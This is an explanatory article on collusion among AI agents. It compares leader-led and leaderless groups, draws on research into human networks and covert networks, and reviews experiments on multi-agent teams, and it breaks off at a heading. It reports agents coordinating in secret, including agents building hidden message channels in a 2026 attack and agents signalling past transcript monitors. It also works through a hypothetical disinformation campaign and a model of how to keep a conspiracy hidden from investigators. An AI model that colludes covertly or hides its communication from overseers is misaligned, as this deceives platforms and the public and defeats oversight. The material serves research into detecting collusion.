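# Collusion among AI agents in social systems: centralised and decentralised coordination

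## What collusion among AI agents is, and what makes a group centralised or decentralised

Collusion among AI agents is coordination between two or more AI systems, usually in secret, against the rules or interests of the system in which they act. That system might be a market, a social media platform, or a safety arrangement in which one AI model checks another's work. Economists and lawyers have long studied collusion among firms, mostly price-fixing. AI widens the subject because one operator can run many copies of the same agent, and because agents can settle on a common course of action that no person asked them to take. Researchers have recently been studying how such groups organise themselves, and whether a group with a leader does more harm, and better withstands attempts to stop it, than a group of equals.

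### Agents and the links between them

An agent here is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes three repeated steps: the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome. The model does the planning. Software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as running code or publishing a post, and turns the results back into text for the model. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, because it has no such loop. Words like "plan" and "collude" are shorthand for patterns of behaviour, and Reid and colleagues use them without implying that the software has human-like understanding or intent.

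Several agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what the others do or know. They can be linked by direct messages, a file they all read and write, or a public medium they all watch. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), describes a harmless case from 2011 in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Those programs were far cruder than today's agents and needed no link other than published prices.

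The members of a system can all be copies of one design, but each running copy works from its own text and behaves as a separate agent. In business, deliberately organised teams of agents were still rare in mid-2026, according to the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent splits a job among worker agents running in parallel. Elsewhere, agents working for different people in a company mostly met through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

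### How a feed links the accounts on a platform

On social media, agents are connected through a recommender. A platform holds far more posts than anyone can read, so this program scores them and fills each user's feed with a small selection. The main simulations of colluding agents all depend on some version of a recommender.

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used OASIS, an open-source simulator of social media in which language models play the users. The instructions to its malicious agents (agents whose prompt gives them a harmful goal) list three factors that govern the feed: whether a post matches the user's interests, how recent it is, and whether the user follows its author. OASIS also offers a "hot score" ranking, which favours posts that are both popular and recent. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues,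 2025), a simulation of a political influence campaign, used a simpler rule in which each account received up to 100 posts per round, half from accounts it followed and half drawn at random from everyone else.

When a feed rewards popularity, likes help decide who sees a post next. Ten accounts that like and re-share each other's posts can push a post in front of strangers, some of whom add likes of their own. Real influence operations (organised campaigns to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them) already exploit this. Orlando and colleagues list the usual tactics as posting at the same moment, flooding a hashtag, and forming rings of accounts that re-share one another. In their simulation, though, the random half of the feed gives no bonus for popularity, so a group would have to reach strangers there by posting a lot or by winning followers. How far a false story spreads in a simulation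 therefore depends in part on a feed rule the researchers chose.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion among AI agents has no agreed definition. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and note that the classic cases are secret and come at the expense of a third party. Ren and colleagues add that the agents depart from the rules the system's designer intended. The older concept of collusion between firms fits AI imperfectly. Intention is hard to ascribe to a basic trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what such an algorithm does. Firms that fix prices are also rivals, and each could gain by undercutting the rest, whereas ten accounts that one operator runs towards one goal have no such reason to cheat each other.

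Economists divide collusion into explicit and tacit, according to whether the parties communicate. If the managers of two neighbouring petrol stations phone each other every morning to agree a price, they are colluding explicitly. Collusion is tacit if they never speak, but each watches the other's sign, learns that the other will match any price cut by lunchtime, and so keeps prices high.

Something like the second case seems to have happened in Germany, where petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across non-monopoly markets. The study measured margins, so the collusion is an inference, as is normal in this area. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a study of price-setting by language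 models, points out that nobody can verify the reasoning that leads human executives to coordinate either, and that enforcement against tacit collusion is based on their conduct.

The line between explicit and tacit collusion is less clear for AI agents than for petrol stations. Two agents can make matching choices because they exchanged messages, or because they run on the same model with the same instructions, which requires no contact. Whether collusion is explicit or tacit is also a separate question from whether the group has a leader. The leaderless agents in Ren and colleagues' study take no orders, but they do communicate, because each reads the others' "reflections", short notes of advice that an agent writes after reviewing the results of its past actions.

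### Collusion on instruction and collusion that arises unprompted

Some agents collude because a person told them to. This is misuse, and the agents are tools, like a botnet. Others collude without being told to, for instance because they have learned that it helps them achieve their goals. A pricing agent instructed only to make a profit may collude as a by-product. In the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, agents coordinated through message channels that they had built and that their designers had not intended.

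In cases of misuse, the question is what a group of agents can do once it has a harmful goal. Researchers can study this by writing the goal into the prompts and measuring the damage, or by examining campaigns that people have run. Experiments that supply the goal cannot show how often agents would adopt it unprompted. That frequency is the main unknown about unprompted collusion, and measuring it requires experiments whose prompts do not mention collusion, along with records of agents in real use.

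*Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, measures the distinction by comparing the collusion that the prompts specify with the collusion that appears in the agents' conversations and actions. Agents told to collude may achieve nothing because they coordinate poorly or because safeguards block them. *Colosseum* calls this "collusion-on-paper". An auditor can also use the comparison to look for collusion that no prompt requested.

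Evidence about instructed collusion applies only in part to collusion that arises without instruction. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used agents instructed to collude to train detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. On a new task, in which instructed agents passed hidden signals in a card game, the best detector for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The detectors carried over only partially to settings where collusion had arisen without instruction. Reading the transcripts would have helped little in one of those settings, where the agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

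Some experiments fall between the two kinds. Orlando and colleagues gave their campaign agents a goal and say that coordination emerged without explicit guidelines on how to work together. But in their appendix, they describe one of the prompts as adding explicit instructions for coordination. At least in that condition, "emergent" is best read as applying to the tactics, since the prompt had already asked the agents to cooperate.

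### Collusion beside miscoordination and conflict

Hammond and colleagues place collusion third in a list of ways that systems of agents fail, after miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. They demonstrate it with two language models. One was trained on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian conventions, which require pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would leave some of them better off and none worse off. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models on managing shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced kept the resource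 from collapsing only 54% of the time. Collusion occurs when agents successfully cooperate in a setting where people wanted them to compete or to check each other.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI agents become better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but they expect that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse. These expectations are connected, because agents must overcome miscoordination among themselves before they can collude.

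If agents want exactly the same thing and can communicate, the simplest way to coordinate is for one of them, the leader, to announce what it will do and for the rest to follow. This works because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. When communication is slow, resource-intensive or risky, agents can rely on conventions or predict what the others will do. Hammond and colleagues suggest that prediction may be easier between systems derived from the same base model, as ten copies of one agent probably are.

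### Four questions inside the word "centralised"

People call a group centralised when it has a leader, but the word bundles several arrangements that can vary separately.

A group without a leader can still pursue a goal set by a single outside party. In the simulations of Ren and colleagues and of Orlando and colleagues, the researchers' prompt sets the goal for both the leaderless groups and the groups with leaders.

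Who assigns tasks is a separate question. When people speak of a leader, they usually mean whoever assigns the tasks. An agent may receive orders, receive advice it can interpret freely, or decide its next step alone.

Groups also differ in who can talk to whom. All messages may pass through one hub, any two members may message each other directly, or members may communicate only on the public platform.

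The last question is who sees the results. A group learns only if someone can connect what it did with what happened, but when a post becomes popular after four accounts have acted on it, it is hard to tell which of them was responsible. Ren and colleagues address this in the prompt, where they remind each agent that its partners may have acted on the same posts and tell it to judge only the figures that its own actions were meant to change. They also give the agents a running record of the group's progress.

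Four forms of organisation recur in the research. The table gives each in its pure version, and actual experiments often mix them.

| Form | Who sets the goal | Who assigns tasks | Who can talk to whom | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding leader | The operator, or the leader | The leader | The leader to everyone | The leader, who passes on what it chooses |
| Orchestrator that merges proposals | The operator | Nobody; members interpret a common plan | Everyone to the orchestrator, and back | Everyone, at each review |
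| Peers who know one another | The operator | Each agent for itself | No orders; members recognise each other's posts | Each agent, from its own feed |
| Agents who share only a goal | The operator | Each agent for itself | Nobody | Each agent, without knowing who its allies are |

The first and third forms differ in several columns. If a group of one form does more harm than a group of the other, the comparison alone cannot show whether the cause was the orders, the flow of messages, or the view of the results.

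### One false story, four groups

Suppose someone sets up ten accounts, each run by an AI agent, to spread a false story that a town's tap water is making children ill. On the second day, account 7 posts the story, posing as a worried parent, and people outside the group begin to share it.

Under a commanding leader, the other nine accounts don't need to notice that the parent's version is spreading. The leader sees this when it reviews the progress of all ten, and tells four accounts to re-share that version, two to reply in support, and three to write similar posts. The leader in the simulation by Ren and colleagues works roughly like this. It sets sub-tasks based on the group's overall progress, for example by picking out topics that have drawn little engagement, and broadcasts them to the active members. The group acts quickly and in step, but if the leader misreads the figures, all ten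 accounts make the same mistake.

With an orchestrator, the group's plan changes only at reviews. Orlando and colleagues also used ten campaign agents and held a review every five rounds. Each agent read a summary of how its own posts and the group's had performed, then proposed three recommendations. A separate agent, the orchestrator, counted which ideas recurred and sent back the five most promising. In the tap-water group, six accounts might propose boosting the parent's post, which would put that idea at or near the top of the list. Account 2 could then re-share the post while account 5 copied its tone, because the plan does not assign actions to particular accounts.

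Peers who know one another act without orders or a common plan. Account 3 finds the parent's post in its feed, recognises account 7 as a partner, sees that strangers are responding, and joins in. The recommender never shows the post to account 9, which carries on with a version that is getting little response. Agents can recognise partners from a list of names in the prompt, as in the work of Orlando and colleagues, or from a marker on partners' posts, as Ren and colleagues describe. Ren and colleagues also let peers read each other's reflections, so an agent in account 9's position could learn of the success without seeing the post.

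In the last form, the ten agents share only a goal. Account 3 may re-share the parent's post because it serves that goal, but it does not know whether the author is an ally or a real parent who believes the story. It cannot favour its partners on purpose or avoid repeating what they have already done. An observer who looked only at the public posts would see ten accounts pushing one story, and might struggle to tell whether any of them had ever been in contact.

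## What research on human groups and covert networks predicts

Researchers studied centralised and decentralised groups of people for decades before they could run groups of AI agents. They controlled who could write to whom in small laboratory groups, modelled how good ideas spread, and mapped the contacts inside price-fixing rings and drug networks. The findings conflict in places, mostly because the groups had different tasks and only some had to stay hidden.

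### Laboratory groups with and without a hub

For the MIT thesis *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns upon Group Performance*, which became a well-known journal article in 1951, Leavitt (1949) seated 100 undergraduates in groups of five around a partitioned table. They could communicate only by pushing written messages through slots, and Leavitt decided which slots were open. In the "wheel", four members could write only to a fifth in the centre. In the "circle", each member could write to two neighbours. A "chain" was a circle with one link missing, and a "Y" was a chain with a fork at one end. Each member held a card showing five of six symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved 15 problems.

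In theory, the minimum number of messages is the same for every pattern. A group of *n* people needs *n* − 1 messages to gather the information in one place and another *n* − 1 to send out the answer, or eight messages for five people. Every wheel group achieved eight on its best trial. The best trials of the other groups averaged 9.8 messages in the Y, 11.2 in the chain and 19.6 in the circle. Leavitt had calculated that the circle could be the quickest pattern, because neighbours can swap information simultaneously, but the circle groups never settled on a consistent procedure. Their fastest correct trials averaged 50.4 seconds, against 32.0 in the wheel. Leavitt considered the timings less important because writing and passing cards took up most of each trial.

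The circle groups also made more mistakes, 16.6 each on average, compared with 9.8 in the wheel and 2.6 in the Y. But one wheel group made 34 errors, more than the other four wheel groups combined, because its central member mistook the early messages for answers and passed them on to everyone else. Circle groups corrected 61% of their errors, a larger share than in any other pattern. Leavitt suggested that people at the edge of a network, who have only one source of information, come to accept whatever they receive from it, whereas people with two sources can compare the two.

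An incidental result bears on how well groups adapt. Some members realised that they could save time by sending the one symbol missing from their card instead of the five on it. All five members adopted this idea in both circle groups where it arose, but only one of the four wheel groups where it arose adopted it fully. In at least one wheel group, someone ordered the member who proposed it not to use it. Leavitt called the pattern suggestive, which seems right for six groups.

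Nobody had appointed leaders in these experiments, but all 23 wheel members who named a leader named the person in the centre. Circle members who named one chose people in various seats. So a group can acquire a leader simply because one member receives everyone's messages. The central members of the wheels also enjoyed their job more, rating it 97 out of 100 on average, while averages for the four outer seats ranged from 20 to 42.5.

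Finding a common symbol is easy once one person has all the cards. Later experimenters, notably the psychologist Marvin Shaw, gave groups harder problems, such as arithmetic that took several steps. In a 1964 review of this work, Shaw concluded that centralised groups were usually faster on simple tasks and decentralised groups on complex ones. He attributed this to "saturation", which happens when a harder task gives the person in the middle more messages and decisions than one person can handle, so the others have to wait.

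Groups do not necessarily develop a hub over time, either. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. Where everyone could write to everyone, the groups mostly continued to do so. Groups in a star organised themselves around its centre. Groups in which each member could reach some but not all of the others appeared to be completely disorganised, so adding a few channels to a star may be worse than leaving it alone or opening every channel.

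These results are much less consistent outside the laboratory. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies of teams with 3 to 15 members, which found that teams did modestly better when they had more internal ties and when their leaders were central. Other studies it cites found that teams performed best with a moderate number of ties, or that the number of ties was unrelated to performance. Real teams choose their own channels and work on many tasks at once, so we would expect a weaker pattern.

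### Exploration and exploitation

Leavitt's groups had to combine facts they already held, but a group that wants to spread a false story has to search for something that works. At each step it can exploit the best option found so far or explore others that may turn out worse. The ten accounts in the tap-water example exploit when they all boost the worried parent's version, and explore when some try a leaked memo or a fake doctor.

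Researchers often picture such a search as a walk over hilly ground in fog, where each location is a possible solution and its height is how well that solution works. Someone who always steps uphill will reach the top of a hill, but it may not be the highest one. A group can explore more hills if its members do not all climb the same one.

*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (David Lazer and Allan Friedman, 2007) simulated 100 problem-solvers connected in a network. Each held a solution consisting of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on several of the others. If a neighbour had a better solution, the solver copied it. Otherwise, the solver changed one choice at random and kept the change if it helped. Fully connected groups improved quickly and then stalled because everybody had copied the same early success. Groups arranged in a line, where solutions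 spread slowly, kept several alternatives for longer and ended up with better solutions.

Experiments with people gave a different result. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, 2012) reported 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 searched a hidden map for oil. In each round, participants saw where their neighbours in the network had drilled and how much they had earned. Every participant had the same number of neighbours, but the networks differed in how many steps separated members, and so in how fast information could spread. Groups in the faster networks did better, even though the map had a tall peak in earnings that was hard to find, which should have favoured slower networks.

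One important difference between the studies is how members use what they learn from each other. Lazer and Friedman's solvers copied automatically whenever a neighbour was ahead, whereas Mason and Watts's participants could copy their neighbours, ignore them, or use their results as a clue about where to drill next. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, built a simulation that can produce both results. It places 16 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and gives each one of 100 "skills", which lets it see the value of certain nearby cells that others would miss. An agent that copies jumps to its best neighbour's location, while one that collaborates stays where it is and learns what its neighbours' skills would reveal nearby. The line beat the fully connected network when the agents only copied, but lost to it when they only collaborated.

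In the same simulation, copying raised the average member's result but lowered the best result that anyone found. On hilly ground, the best member of a group of copiers did worse than the best of 16 agents who never communicated. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, described the same trade-off in people and found that groups could largely avoid it by communicating only some of the time. Akçakır and colleagues' agents did well on both measures when they collaborated first and copied later. With that sequence, the fully connected network did better than the line.

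It is less certain whether copying explains the conflict between the two original studies. Akçakır and colleagues did not measure what Mason and Watts's participants were doing, and they call for an experiment that limits people to copying. Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) comes close. It reports 16 competitions among data scientists who adopted another person's statistical model only if it was better than their own, and the groups in slow networks found the better solutions every time. The effect of network speed also depends on whom people copy. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* summarises a 2016 study in which fast networks did better when members followed the most common solution and slower networks did better when members copied the best performer. Together, these studies make it hard to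 defend a general rule that slow sharing is better.

The network studies also provide little evidence about leaders, because none of the networks had a member who gave orders. A leaderless group can also share information very fast, as when every agent reads every other agent's notes. Ren and colleagues' claim that leaderless AI agents explore more therefore needs its own evidence. A leader could order ten accounts to try ten different stories, while ten peers would explore very little if they all copied the first success.

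### Efficiency and secrecy

Unlike laboratory groups, a conspiracy has something to hide, and each contact that helps its members coordinate is also one an investigator can trace.

In *The Social Organization of Conspiracy* (1993), Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied records of three price-fixing conspiracies among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The simpler conspiracies, in switchgear and transformers, had loose networks, while the more complicated one, in turbines, had a central hub. The laboratory results would predict the opposite if the conspirators had organised for efficiency. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment had shaped the networks more than efficiency had, although the turbine conspirators' need to exchange complicated information still drew them together. A participant's position in the network also helped to predict whether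 a court found him guilty.

How a covert group balances efficiency against security depends on its aim. Carlo Morselli and colleagues (2007), in *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks*, compared a drug-importing network with the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The traffickers needed a steady income, so they had to act and communicate often, and a busy core formed. The terrorists could wait years for a single operation, so they could keep their contacts few and spread out. By this reasoning, AI agents that have to respond to a feed every hour should form networks more like the traffickers'.

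Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (2009), turned the dilemma into a mathematical problem. Their model treats efficiency and secrecy as two parties bargaining over the shape of the network. In its simplest version:

- Efficiency is 1 divided by the mean distance, where the distance between two members is the smallest number of links a message must cross. A fully connected group scores 1.
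- Secrecy is the share of the group that is expected to stay hidden after investigators catch one member, assuming that they also find everyone with a direct link to that member.
- The best network is the one with the highest product of the two scores.

For example, in a group of ten arranged as a star, one hub is linked to each of the other nine members. In a ring, each member is linked to two neighbours. In a fully connected group, every member is linked to every other member.

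| Measure | Star | Ring | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 9 | 10 | 45 |
| Mean distance between members | 1.8 | about 2.8 | 1 |
| Average contacts exposed when one member is caught | 1.8 | 2 | 9 |
| Largest connected group after the best-connected member is removed | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The star has 45 pairs of members. Nine pairs include the hub and are one link apart, and the other 36 are two links apart, so the distances add up to 81 links and the mean is 1.8. Catching the hub exposes nine people, while catching any other member exposes only the hub, so the average number of contacts exposed is also 1.8.

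On these figures, the star looks like a better way to organise a conspiracy than the ring or the fully connected group. When investigators catch one member at random, 2.8 members of the star are exposed on average, including the person caught, so its secrecy score is 0.72. Its efficiency is 1 divided by 1.8, or 0.56, and multiplying the two gives an overall score of 0.40. The ring scores about 0.25. The fully connected group scores zero, because catching any member exposes everyone.

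That ranking depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that investigators are equally likely to catch each member. But a hub that handles every message is usually easier to notice than the members it writes to. If the hub is as likely to be caught as the other nine members combined, the average number of contacts exposed rises from 1.8 to 5, the star's secrecy falls to 0.40, and its overall score drops to 0.22, slightly below the ring's.

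The other assumption is that catching a member reveals all of that member's contacts. If investigators have less than a 50% chance of tracing each contact, and every member is again equally likely to be caught, the fully connected group does better than the star. The chance might be that low for ten agents that delete or encrypt their messages, but not if their operator keeps complete logs on a server that the police can seize.

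The last row of the table shows the effect of losing one member, which the secrecy score leaves out. Removing the hub of a star leaves nine people who cannot reach each other. Removing one member of a ring leaves a line of nine, still connected but with a longer mean distance of 3.3. In the fully connected group, the remaining members are all still directly linked. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) found that networks which balance secrecy against the flow of information withstand the capture of their best-connected members well. A pure star does not, so the finding must rest on networks whose links are more spread out.

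Real covert networks don't follow the models closely. According to the sociologist Nick Crossley, their structures vary with the conditions they face and with how they try to stay secret, and he questions the early assumption that secrecy pushes them all towards one shape. Manzi and Calderoni write in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* that little is known about how the balance between efficiency and security affects a drug-trafficking group's ability to survive sustained policing. The models are more useful for identifying which facts matter, such as how visible the hub is, than for predicting the form a given group will take.

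### What carries over to AI agents

Some predictions do not depend on human psychology and should apply to AI agents too. A leader should help most when the task is simple and the group mainly needs to act at the same time, such as when ten accounts must re-share one post within an hour. A leader should help less as the work becomes harder to plan centrally. The leader's errors should spread to the whole group, while peers with several sources of information are more likely to catch errors. Removing the leader should do more damage than removing any one peer. A leaderless group whose members all exchange messages should be easier to expose than one whose members rarely communicate.

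The research supports the prediction that leaderless groups adapt better, but only for groups whose members hold different information or try different things, and do not all copy the first success. Researchers comparing leader-led and leaderless agents would need to record both conditions before they could explain why one group did better.

Several of these predictions are weaker for AI agents because agents are easy to copy. An operator who loses a leading agent can start another copy with the same instructions and, if the records survive, the same memory, instead of having to find and trust a new leader as in a human conspiracy. The star in the table is then broken only until the replacement is running. Saturation may also set in later, because a language model can read hundreds of short reports far faster than one of Leavitt's undergraduates could read cards. How much later has to be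 measured, since a model can still misread or overlook items in a long text.

The opposite worry with identical models is that the group lacks variety. In Akçakır and colleagues' simulation, collaboration helps because neighbours have different skills. If all 16 agents had the same skill, an agent could learn nothing from a neighbour that it could not already see, and collaborating would have no advantage. Ten copies of one model may come close to this, although different instructions, different feeds and chance variation in their outputs will make them differ somewhat. They may also make the same mistake independently, which would weaken the error correction that Leavitt saw in the circle. However, if copies of one model can predict each other more easily, as Hammond and colleagues suggest, the table understates how well they coordinate, because it counts only links. It could also understate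 their risk of detection, since finding one of ten accounts that write alike can lead to the others even if they have never been in contact.

The effect of AI agents having no fear of punishment is harder to assess. *Interrogation Methods and Terror Networks* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models terrorist groups that choose their structure in response to what the authorities can learn from detainees. Sharing information widely becomes more dangerous when a captured member is likely to reveal more. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and investigators who obtain its logs can read every message it received without its cooperation. Unless its instructions or training lead it to avoid exposure, it has no evident reason to limit its contacts. Groups of AI agents might therefore communicate more openly than human conspirators would, which would make them efficient and fairly easy to trace. However,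 the person running them can still be punished, and may require them to be secretive.

Boredom and resentment probably do not carry over to AI agents either. Leavitt expected communication patterns to be least durable when they left most members with little to do. When he tried the chain on a group of graduate students, the two at the ends pulled down the partitions and flipped switches at random. An AI agent that spends a week re-sharing posts on a leader's orders has no obvious equivalent of this frustration. If so, centralisation would lack one of the drawbacks it has in human groups, and leader-led groups of AI agents could be more stable than the human evidence suggests.

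## Controlled tests of leaders and peers in AI agent teams

Researchers can test predictions based on human groups by giving several teams of AI agents the same task and varying how each team is organised. These experiments use ordinary tasks, such as analysing a company's finances or fixing a software bug, so they show how a leader helps or hinders a team when the agents have no harmful goal.

### Where a coordinator helped and where it hurt

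In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five arrangements:

- **Single agent:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task among three agents and checks their results, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
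- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages.

Kim and colleagues tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same average budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Otherwise a team could look better than one agent merely by using more computing, a problem that *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also raises. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks.

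| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, centralised teams succeeded 27.8% of the time and single agents 34.4%.

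Financial analysis suited teams because it splits into parts. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps that one agent can take in three turns. The centralised teams still split it up, assigning one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

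Results differed much less between centralised and decentralised teams than between tasks. In the table, the two kinds of team are never more than about five percentage points apart, and each is ahead on some tasks. Results were also mixed when Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web research. The teams tied with GPT-5.2, the decentralised team won with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the centralised team won with Gemini 3.0 Flash. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varies how much a central agent leaves for others to decide, and likewise reports that this affected how teams organised themselves less than the task domain did.

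A single agent averaged 7.2 turns of reasoning per task, compared with 26.1 for a decentralised team and 27.7 for a centralised one. With a fixed budget, more turns leave less reasoning for each. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, but this extrapolates from much smaller teams. Large teams may be able to avoid some of this overhead. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), leaderless agents that shared a datastore kept improving up to 128 members. The paper attributes the poor returns in other large teams to agents having to read unlimited amounts of each other's text.

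### How far errors grew

The strongest evidence for having a leader in Kim and colleagues' study seems to be their measure of "error amplification". On a scale where a single agent scores 1, independent teams scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, hybrids 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4. Kim and colleagues say this is because the orchestrator catches mistakes before they enter the final answer.

These error amplification figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce while working. They don't compare numbers of wrong answers. Single agents already failed about half of their tasks, so independent teams could not have failed seventeen times as many. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Error amplification by itself had no significant effect on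 success once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, although it seemed to reduce success more on tasks where single agents already did well.

Error rates by type suggest that peers catch many of the same mistakes as a leader. Agents overlooked something established earlier at a rate of 8.3% in centralised teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. For contradictions, the rates were 9.1%, 11.5% and 16.8%. The independent teams did badly because, unlike the debating peers in decentralised teams, nobody compared their answers. So most of the benefit appears to come from checking, which a team can do without a leader.

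A leader also does not guarantee effective checking. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested centralised teams in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database, and a third advised on company policy. The study tested Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and hurt when it solves more. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, even though preventing them was the main reason to expect a team to help.

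Yang and Shi acknowledge that their orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the database tools. The database agent deviated from about three quarters of the orders it received to change records, and the policy adviser could not veto changes. Their result is therefore weak evidence against well-designed leaders and no evidence about leaderless teams, which they did not test. It does show that a coordinator may catch few mistakes when it lacks the relevant information and no agent can block them.

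### When one member goes bad

Honest mistakes are easier to catch than errors an agent is trying to hide. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sabotaged one member of a team and measured how much worse the team did at coding, mathematics, translation and judging text. One method rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make errors its teammates were unlikely to notice. The other intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, corrupted a fifth of the lines or sentences in each.

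Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where work passes in one direction, by 10.5% in flat groups, where members exchange messages as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods. The three structures ranked in the same order for both methods and for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues suggest that performance fell least in hierarchies because an agent at the top saw several versions of the answer and could reject a bad one.

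This ranking may not generalise. Huang and colleagues represented each structure with two existing systems, which also differed in other ways. One of the "flat groups" was a pair of agents, and the other was a single model playing two to five characters. The models are also old by current standards. Most importantly, the faulty member of each hierarchy in the main tests was a worker, such as one of two debaters, and never the judge above them.

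Huang and colleagues also tested repairs, and the results are perhaps more informative than the ranking. A chain of coding agents scored 76.2 when all its agents worked properly and 43.3 when the coder's instructions had been rewritten. Telling every agent that it could challenge the others' work raised the score to 70.7. Adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages raised it to 74.4, and doing both raised it to 75.0. Permission to challenge therefore recovered most of the loss without adding an agent or giving any agent authority over another.

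More recent work supports the finding that chains are fragile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Jia and colleagues (2026) found that when later agents could send work back, teams neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a one-way pipeline collapse. Stronger models did not always make the teams more robust.

The advantage of hierarchies over flat groups has been less consistent. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 29,000 tests in which they dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents. Under these faults, flat groups succeeded 53.0% of the time, chains 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%. Almost all of the difference arose when an agent passed its evidence to another agent that checked it or made the decision. If that message never arrived, flat groups succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the others,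 because the deciding agent could usually get the evidence by another route. At the two earlier steps the researchers disrupted, success rates differed by less than one percentage point between structures.

These two results can be reconciled because, in both, the more robust team was the one whose decision-maker had more than one source. The agent at the top of Huang and colleagues' hierarchies could compare several answers, and the deciding agent in Zhou and colleagues' flat groups had a second way to get the evidence. Leavitt offered a similar explanation for why his circle groups corrected more of their errors.

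*MESA* (2026) further supports this explanation. It corrupted one communication channel at a time. On a customer-service task, the attack succeeded about 35% of the time when agents were connected in a chain and 10% when they were all connected to each other. On a debate task, it succeeded 7% of the time on average. The customer-service agents each held different facts, so one bad channel could mislead their supervisor, whereas every debater had the whole question.

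Having several sources helps a team only if it uses them. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) describes many failures in which an agent merging the work of several branches received a detail from one branch but left it out of the merged response. An orchestrator that keeps only the most common proposals, like the one in Orlando and colleagues' influence campaign, could lose a correct warning from one member in the same way.

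The effect of a bad member also depends on whether it is silent or misleading. The shared-datastore study gave groups of healthy agents an extra member that failed at every step. A group with seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without the failing member, because no other agent was waiting for its work. A member that publishes convincing falsehoods would be a harder test.

### When the leader is the weak point

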